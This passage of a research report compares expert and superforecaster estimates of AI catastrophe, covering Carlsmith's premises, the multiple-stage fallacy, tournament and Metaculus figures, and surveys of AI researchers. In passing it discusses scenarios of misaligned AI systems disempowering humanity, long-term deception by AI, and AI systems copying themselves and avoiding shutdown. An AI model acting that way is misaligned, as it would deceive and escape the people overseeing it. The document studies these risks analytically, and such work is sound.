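Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 only 20% because he expects rivals to keep a misaligned system in check. He compares such a system to Amazon and the Chinese state. He thinks these powerful organisations have aims that conflict with other people's, but that competition limits their power. By the time dangerous systems exist, he expects people to have many other AI systems that can defend networks and help with alignment. Governments could also block shipments of chips or destroy data centres. He takes long-term deception more seriously, but doubts that many separate systems could all seem harmless for years until the world's armed forces depended on them.

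Carlsmith replied that rivalry among misaligned systems protects people only if people can still compete using the tools they control. If nobody has learned to align such systems, everyone's will be misaligned for the same reason, without any conspiracy. He added that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, so one could be dangerous while running on a small share of the world's chips.

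Aschenbrenner's low conditional lethality of 10% may come partly from reading the questions in a way that discounts milder outcomes twice. He mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment under premise 5, and then assigned 50% to premise 6, partly because the AI systems might have better values than humans.

At the other extreme, Soares gave premise 5 a probability of 95%. He thinks few AI failures would be both that large and correctable, and he expects people to waste any warning they get. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that it would not lead even to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He argued that AI would be harder to restrict because huge businesses would defend it, while only a handful of academics defend gain-of-function research. Kokotajlo also gave 95% and doubted that civilization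 would respond adequately.

Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the reaction could include research bans and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a partial disaster was unlikely. Carlsmith also wrote that he was thinking of revising his answer to premise 5, because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage and those with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.

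A reviewer can be optimistic about correction and still give premise 5 a high probability. The anonymous software engineer gave premise 4 only 10%, expecting early warnings to prevent large failures. If one happened anyway, the engineer thought it 90% likely to end in permanent disempowerment. Aschenbrenner also trusted people to correct AI systems, but expected them to do it after the trillion dollars of damage. Their occurrence probabilities are similar, at 3.6% and 5.2%, but their conditional lethalities are 63% and 10%, largely because they expect correction at different points.

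Garfinkel questions whether the estimate should be split at premise 4 at all. A trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a financial crash to a laboratory leak, and these would indicate very different degrees of misalignment, so he would rather estimate permanent disempowerment directly. If other respondents had the same difficulty, their answers to premise 5 differ partly because they had different disasters in mind.

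He was equally unsure what disempowerment would look like, and whether it would come from one disaster or gradually. In reply, Carlsmith put most weight on two possibilities, that a few AI systems gain a decisive advantage, or that misaligned systems around the world gain power over perhaps less than five years without any coordinated rebellion. He was more hopeful about slower versions, because people would have time to notice and organise.

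### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think the six-step structure itself produces low estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability, multiplying them and getting a result that is much too low.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, describes a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages and had at most a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 75% on prediction markets. A low initial estimate may have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had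 passed four stages would still have at most a 50% chance at each of the others.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection must be to the numbers people put in. Soares argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at every step. Six such steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Later steps should often get much more extreme probabilities, because whatever made the early steps come true probably makes the later ones likely too.

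Soares also objects that Carlsmith requires every step to hold for catastrophe, while survival needs only one step to fail. One could instead write an argument in which survival requires several conditions. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take the problem seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. These numbers are illustrative, not Soares's own estimates.

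Lifland makes a related complaint about framing. He thinks people should approach AI as players often approach strategy board games, by looking for positions from which they are likely to win. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular set of systems will disempower humanity. Lifland would ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems, which is harder when many developers can build them. He suspects that readers who don't frame the question this way will give probabilities that are too low.

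Carlsmith replied to Lifland that judging whether the world reaches a good state would bring in misuse of AI, risks unrelated to AI and much else that his report leaves out. But he accepted that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. He replied to Soares that some arguments do have many steps, and gave the example of predicting that a man will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him. In such cases, he argued, the probabilities of the steps should be multiplied. If one underlying cause makes several steps likely, he thought the analyst should make that cause a premise. He also doubted that survival strictly requires all three conditions in the reversed argument.

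In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends staged estimates more generally. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Before building the model, Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen the probability that would persuade him to sign up, so he wasn't adding stages to justify doubts he already had. He thinks working through the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans.

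### Does the fallacy affect the split?

The fallacy can distort the split as well as the total, because failing to update on earlier steps causes the largest errors late in the chain. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments and companies are equally likely to manage AI well or badly. If they manage it well, she puts the chance of failure at 5% and the conditional lethality at 10%. If they manage it badly, she puts them at 45% and 70%. Her overall chance of failure is 25%.

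Nine in ten of the failures she expects happen in the badly managed world, so the correct conditional lethality is 64% and the correct total risk is 16%. If she simply averages the two conditional lethalities, she gets 40% and a total risk of 10%. Her occurrence probability is right in both calculations, so the mistake is only in the conditional lethality. The same mistake in premises 2 to 4 would make the occurrence probability too low as well.

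Lifland's point about many developers also affects both probabilities. More developers mean more chances of a first failure. They also make recovery harder, because premise 5 covers the combined effect of misaligned systems up to 2070, and people who contain one system still have to deal with the next. A forecaster who imagines a single incident will probably give too low a probability.

The published answers contain some evidence that multiplying the six premises biases the total downward. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their direct estimate was 15%. A mismatch that large could also mean the forecaster misread a question.

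Good Judgment specifically asked the superforecasters whether the products of their premise probabilities differed from their direct estimates, so they had a chance to notice the problem. Assigning the entire mismatch between their 0.2% product and their 1% direct estimate to the steps after the failure raises their conditional lethality from 2% to 9.6%, which is still only about a quarter of Carlsmith's. That closes about 53% of the gap over recovery on the logarithmic scale used above, so on the group's own numbers, the fallacy could explain about half of that disagreement.

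### Progress since 2023

AI has advanced faster since May 2023 than most superforecasters expected, and their views have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts and superforecasters how important a technology AI will be. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters in the first round most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By the eighth round, the most common choice among those who answered both rounds was "technology of the century". These superforecasters may not be the same people who answered Good Judgment's questions.

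This record is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' answer to premise 1, but that answer was already 80%. Setting premises 1 and 2 to 100% raises their occurrence probability only from 10.4% to 14.5%. The record would also have to change their views on alignment or on the damage misaligned systems do to make a large difference. For example, replacing only their 25% for premise 4 with Carlsmith's 65% would raise their occurrence probability from 10.4% to 27%.

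The forecasts also depend on how AI is defined. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave Carlsmith's more narrowly defined systems. Superforecasters in a separate 2022 tournament put the chance of AGI by then at 13%, under a demanding definition based on AI replacing human labour. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* cautions that nobody had evaluated superforecasters on predictions over such a long period.

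We can infer much less from their record about premise 5, because misjudging how quickly AI improves is different from misjudging how well governments and companies respond to a disaster. No misaligned AI system has yet caused the kind of failure that would test those answers. Faster progress leaves less time for correction, which is some reason to raise the probability of premise 5, but we can't tell from this how large the increase should be.

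The 2070 deadline may also have kept the superforecasters' answers to premise 5 low. When Good Judgment asked them to assume AGI by 2070 and consider the period up to 2200, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential, compared with 1% for power-seeking AI by 2070. The increase can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the question about 2200 also assumed AGI and didn't require a trillion-dollar failure first.

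## Forecasts that ask about catastrophe and extinction separately

Carlsmith's premises tie the chance of a failure to one account of how it would happen. Other forecasters have answered the simpler questions of how likely AI is to kill a large share of humanity and how likely it is to kill everyone or nearly everyone. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the implied chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill everyone or nearly everyone. Three groups have answered both questions for AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In all three, this chance is much higher for AI than for nuclear war or pandemics, but the AI figure ranges from 18% to 100% between groups.

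These questions count only deaths, so they leave out a permanent loss of control that people survive. Conditional lethality here therefore means only the chance of extinction or near-extinction given the catastrophe.

### The three groups and their questions

The oldest figures come from an informal questionnaire at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). For each hazard, participants estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. Nobody rewarded them for accuracy, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe the results as best guesses. They report medians but not the number of respondents, and they omit blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

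The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The AI questions had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

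Participants could win money for persuasive written arguments and for accurate forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, the institute used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. The institute left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked about both engineered and natural pathogens in a single survey afterwards, without the tournament's months of discussion.

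Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its Ragnarök series opened in October 2018 with a question by Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The whole fall must happen within a five-year period. Related questions ask which hazard would be responsible and whether the population would fall by at least 95% within 25 years, which the series treats as near-extinction. By about August 2025, 398 people had answered the opening question. Their combined forecast was 35%, with a spread from 10% to 60%.

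### AI compared with other hazards

The table shows each group's implied conditional lethality by 2100. This report calculated each ratio by dividing the published probability of extinction or near-extinction by the published probability of the catastrophe. The brackets give the two probabilities in that order, in per cent. For 2008, the catastrophe is a billion deaths.

| Hazard | Oxford conference, 2008 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Metaculus, September 2023 |
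|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% (5 / 5) | 18% (0.38 / 2.13) | 55% (3.39 / 6.16) |
| Nuclear war | 10% (1 / 10) | 1.9% (0.074 / 4) | 2.1% (0.06 / 2.86) |
| Engineered pathogens | 20% (2 / 10) | 1.25% (0.01 / 0.8) | 4.6% (0.07 / 1.52) |
| Natural pathogens | 1% (0.05 / 5) | 0.18% (0.0018 / 1) | no near-extinction figure |
| Nanotechnology | 50% (5 / 10) | no question | about 50% (0.01 / 0.02) |

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which implies a 25% chance of extinction if a catastrophe occurs. They thought an AI catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar chances that one would end in extinction. On the logarithmic scale used for Carlsmith and the Good Judgment forecasters, about 84% of the disagreement over AI extinction is about whether the catastrophe happens. The Good Judgment medians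 suggested roughly the reverse, and one likely reason is the choice of intermediate event. Forecasters have more room to disagree about whether things would get worse after a trillion dollars of damage than after a tenth of humanity has died.

The estimated chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction is about ten times as high for AI as for nuclear war in the 2008 survey and the tournament, and about 26 times as high on Metaculus. This ordering is better supported than any individual percentage because it appears in three groups that used different thresholds and incentives. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

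The pattern may partly reflect how familiar people are with each risk. They have long experience of wars and epidemics, and know that these leave survivors. They can only imagine advanced nanotechnology or superintelligent AI, and may define these by their power to destroy. The 2008 participants' answers implied a conditional lethality of 50% for both nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents. The 100% figure for AI also reflects the wording of the question, which covered only deaths from *superintelligent* AI and so excluded disasters caused by weaker systems, the ones people would be most likely to survive. At the lower threshold of a million deaths, the median estimate for AI was 10%, so the implied lethality falls to 50%.

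The different thresholds also matter. A 95% fall in today's population would leave roughly 400 million people alive, about 80,000 times the tournament's limit for extinction, so some disasters would count as near-extinction on Metaculus but only as catastrophes in the tournament. This should raise every Metaculus figure relative to the tournament's, yet the two figures for nuclear war are almost the same. The looser threshold may explain some of the gap between 18% and 55% for AI, but Metaculus forecasters probably also thought AI was more dangerous than the tournament's forecasters did.

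Hadshar lists Carlsmith's implied 14% chance of a trillion-dollar failure beside the tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure is useful context, but its threshold isn't comparable to the tournament's.

### The problem with dividing medians

Each ratio in the table divides one group median by another, so, like the Good Judgment figures, it can be far from the typical forecaster's view. Suppose three people give these forecasts:

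| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Ben | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chloe | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Median | 2% | 0.38% | 5% |

The three people's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction are close to the superforecasters' real medians. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a 19% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, but two of the three people put that chance at 5%. The 19% combines two people's views, because the median catastrophe forecast is Ben's and the median extinction forecast is Ana's.

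The median of the individual ratios isn't quite right either for someone who trusts all three forecasters equally. She should average their probabilities first, which gives 4.3% for the catastrophe and 0.33% for extinction, and then divide to get 7.5%. This rightly gives more weight to forecasters who thought the catastrophe more likely. The error can also go the other way, so nobody can tell from the medians alone whether 18% is too high or too low.

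The problem gets worse when different people answer the two questions. In the tournament, the two groups probably overlapped almost completely. 88 superforecasters answered each AI question, while 30 experts answered one and 29 answered the other. On Metaculus, people choose which questions to answer. In the 2008 survey, anyone who gave a figure for a billion deaths but left extinction blank affected only the first median.

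### Why the figure rises with the deadline

The superforecasters' answers imply that, if AI causes a catastrophe, the chance that it also causes extinction is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Doing the same calculation for other groups and hazards helps show what these figures might mean.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
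| AI, superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 10% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Natural disasters such as asteroids, superforecasters | 15% | 9% | 9% |

A natural interpretation is that forecasters expected later AI systems to be more capable, and so more able to turn a catastrophe into extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, while the experts gave 9%. (The question would be settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom said AGI existed.) An AI catastrophe before 2030 would therefore probably have involved weaker systems, for example in a war or an infrastructure failure, which people usually survive.

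Subtracting each forecast from the next one makes the pattern clearer. Between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' medians rise by 0.72 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.03 for extinction, a ratio of about 4%. Between 2050 and 2100, they rise by 1.4 and 0.35, a ratio of 25%. The experts' ratios for the same periods are 23% and 27%. So the two groups imply nearly the same chance that a catastrophe in the second half of the century would lead to extinction, and differ mainly over earlier catastrophes. These ratios have all the problems of dividing medians, and also assume that any extinction happens in the same period as the catastrophe that leads to it.

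The deadline creates some of the rise. As with Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, a catastrophe can happen before the deadline and the resulting extinction after it, and a short deadline excludes more of these delayed extinctions than a long one. But this can't explain why the superforecasters' ratio is still only 4% between 2030 and 2050, when the total would include any such delayed extinctions.

The nuclear figures give reason to doubt that capability explains the whole rise. They increase about ninefold between 2030 and 2100, compared with eighteenfold for AI, even though nuclear weapons can already destroy cities. Forecasters may write down an extremely small number when asked about extinction within eight years. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and people have little practice at telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.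 An answer of one in a hundred thousand instead would raise a conditional lethality of 1% to 10%. The figures from the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores show no steady rise, but that group had only 16 people.

If capability does explain much of the rise, these forecasters may need to revise their estimates for 2050, because AI has advanced faster than they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems won gold in July 2025. A superforecaster who now expects highly capable AI decades earlier should raise the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 and multiply it by something closer to the later 25%. The chance of extinction by 2050 would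 then rise proportionally much more than the chance of catastrophe.

### A direct answer from Metaculus

Asking people directly for the chance of extinction given a catastrophe avoids dividing one median by another. The Ragnarök series includes such a question, about whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The forecast was 22% in about August 2025, according to a list of related questions shown beside Tamay's opening question.

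That is far below the 55% implied by the site's forecasts in September 2023. Between June 2022 and September 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubled from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the implied conditional lethality rose only from 51% to 55%. Nearly all the increase in near-extinction risk came from the higher chance of catastrophe.

Some of the later fall may come from how Metaculus combines answers. The 2023 forecasts gave more weight to people with better track records, while the site labels the 2025 forecast on the opening question a community prediction, which doesn't use that weighting. If the fall is real, people may have become more optimistic about survival, or they may have started to expect more AI catastrophes of a less extreme kind. The second possibility would not make extinction any less likely. For example, a forecaster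 who kept the chance of near-extinction from AI at 3.39% but raised the chance of an AI catastrophe to 15.4% would get a conditional lethality of 22%.

On the same list, the figure was 23.9% for catastrophes from unspecified "other" risks and 1% for climate disasters. By this measure, AI no longer stood out from the "other" risks, which forecasters know almost nothing about. This fits the suspicion that some of AI's high figure comes from its unfamiliarity.

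### What the scoring rewards

Metaculus questions about 2100 give forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. A forecaster who predicts survival may earn points if people survive, but can't lose any if they don't, because nobody will be left to score the forecast. This lowers forecasts of extinction more than forecasts of lesser catastrophes, and so lowers the implied chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction. The effect is probably small, since few people expect to care about their Metaculus points in 2100, but for the same reason the points do little to encourage accuracy.

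Even when outcomes are judged perfectly, scores can barely distinguish some very different forecasts of extinction. Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person gives extinction a probability of 0.38% and another gives it 0.0038%. If extinction doesn't happen, their penalties differ by only about 0.000014. Yet if both gave catastrophe the same probability, the first person's chance of extinction given a catastrophe is a hundred times the second's.

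Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to test forecasters without waiting for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* presents it as a method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively. In an experiment with forecasts whose accuracy researchers could check, it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. For extinction in 2100, though, it directly rewards forecasters for knowing other people's opinions, which could all be wrong in the same direction.

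This choice affects the conditional lethality a lot. Forecasts from the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score imply 5% for AI by 2100, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. Those from the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, imply 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts. If reciprocal scores identify the best long-range forecasters, a figure well below 18% is preferable. But superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which would have lowered their scores whether or not they were right about AI.

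Accuracy on short-range questions hasn't settled who deserves more trust either. In the institute's review of 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

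The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. One of the institute's employees replied that the team was surprised by the size of the effect, but that it was probably smaller for tournament participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability. Even a much smaller effect would be a serious problem for a ratio whose numerator is below 1%.

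### Extinction given AGI

After the tournament, the institute asked many participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the AI experts' was 6% and 7%. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.225%.

These are conditional probabilities, but they aren't conditional lethalities, because the condition is a technology and not a failure. AGI could arrive and do no serious harm. If F is an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, then

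P(extinction given AGI) = P(F given AGI) × P(extinction given F and AGI) + P(extinction without F, given AGI)

If the last term is zero, the superforecasters' 1% could come from a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, or from a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance that it leads to extinction. These two possibilities differ as much as Ruth's and Omar's views do. The question also covered extinction from any cause, so some of the 1% may have nothing to do with AI.

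The answers show how much the superforecasters' low estimates depended on doubts about when AGI would arrive. Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples their estimate, but only to 1%, a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption.

### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31.

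The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

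Timelines explain little of that gap. The concerned group gave a median 88% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. But the two groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to pull far ahead of humans in everything, and about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The difficulty of killing everyone mainly affects conditional lethality, as does society's response once the harm has begun. Rosenberg and colleagues report no forecast for a lesser catastrophe by 2100, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from conditional lethality.

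The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species when more intelligent humans arrived, such as the large mammals on most continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and would give more weight to a demonstration. One of the most useful questions the groups found was whether testers would show by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

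The groups' forecasts were much closer when the deadline was a thousand years away and the question covered more outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy. These figures don't show agreement about extinction, because they include disasters from which humanity could recover. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

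### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a survey of its regular panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. For a catastrophe by 2050, the figures were 5% and 1%. Rapid progress meant AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

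The published results contain no separate forecast of extinction, so they update only the occurrence probability. Dividing the tournament experts' 6% chance of extinction given AGI by the new 10% would give an unreliable 60%, because the two forecasts come from different groups of people and define advanced AI differently, and the 6% includes extinction from any cause.

The panel also forecast a much smaller failure, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If the experts' overall chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 lies between their slow and rapid figures, only about 2% to 8% of the futures with the smaller event also contain such a catastrophe (own arithmetic). Most of these experts seem to expect serious AI accidents, but not ones that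 grow into global disasters.

For another question, the institute calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each person attributes to AI if progress is rapid, then took the median. Ideally, the conditional lethality should be calculated the same way. The median expert's share was 67%. Dividing the group medians, 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe of any kind, gives the same answer. This shortcut can therefore work well, though probabilities of 10% and 15% are much easier to compare than 2.13% and 0.38%.

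In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules first.

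## Surveys and headline figures that ask one combined question

Participants in the tournament and on Metaculus at least gave separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. In most surveys, people give only one number, and nearly all the p(doom) figures that journalists quote are single numbers. These numbers often also combine extinction with other outcomes.

### The AI Impacts questions

The best-known survey is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Respondents received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a deadline.

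All respondents received a fourth question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The sample sizes and the last column come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal version of the results.

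| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

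No row gives enough information to calculate conditional lethality, the chance that a failure cannot be undone if it happens. The second question comes closest because it names an intermediate event, people becoming unable to control advanced AI. But respondents gave only the chance that this happens and ends in extinction or disempowerment. A respondent who wrote 10% might have thought loss of control was certain but usually survivable, or unlikely but always permanent. Also asking for the chance of losing control at all would have distinguished these views.

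The answers are also inconsistent, which makes small differences between surveys hard to interpret. Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row should be no higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The fourth row should probably be the highest, since it assumes very powerful machines exist, but it has the lowest mean. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The fourth row's low mean gives his objection some support, because only that question also offered good and neutral outcomes.

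The fourth question can't be used to calculate a conditional lethality, because it is about AI's overall impact in the long run. Dividing the mean for "extremely bad" (9%) by the total for both bad categories (27%) gives a third, but the 27% can leave out failures that people recover from. If AI killed a billion people and the survivors then used it to cure every disease, a respondent could reasonably call the overall impact good.

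A similar problem affects the survey's question about how much concern 11 scenarios deserve, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating could mean respondents consider a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both, and that the results can't show which.

AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published a newer edition, although Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. More recent surveys have asked researchers different questions. A team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, asked over 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI, but didn't ask for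 probabilities. In November 2026 Sandle, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view because they expect a failure or because they doubt that people would recover from one.

### Safety leaders, p(doom) figures and Ord's one in ten

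In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is tiny rarely go to such a summit, so these figures are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

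The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. Respondents also interpreted it differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. The 25% therefore summarises forecasts of different events.

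Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event, using a version of AI Impacts' first question that added the word "unimpeded". Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The combined figures don't show whether this audience thought failures were more likely or recovery was harder.

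In a September 2026 post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. This figure is unusually precise. It covers only extinction, so his figure for all unrecoverable outcomes must be at least as high. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways.

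The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has also put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. Unlike his earlier answers to Carlsmith's premises, this figure can't be split into the chance that a failure occurs and the chance that it causes extinction if it does. We also can't tell from comparing it with those answers whether he has become more worried, because it covers a different event.

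The other two figures in the table are older but still widely quoted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". The philosopher Toby Ord gave one in ten in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| | Figure | Event | Deadline |
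|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 |
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills every human | 2036 |
| Nanda | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | none reported |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | none reported |
| Ord | 10% | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 2120 |

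None of these figures is explicitly conditional on AGI arriving, and none comes with a separate probability that a failure would be lethal if it occurred. Hubinger, Nanda, Ord and the summit attendees gave probabilities for a final outcome but not for a lesser failure to compare it with. Amodei's wording is closer to the probability that a failure occurs, and he would also need to estimate the chance that civilization never recovers.

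### How people misread combined figures

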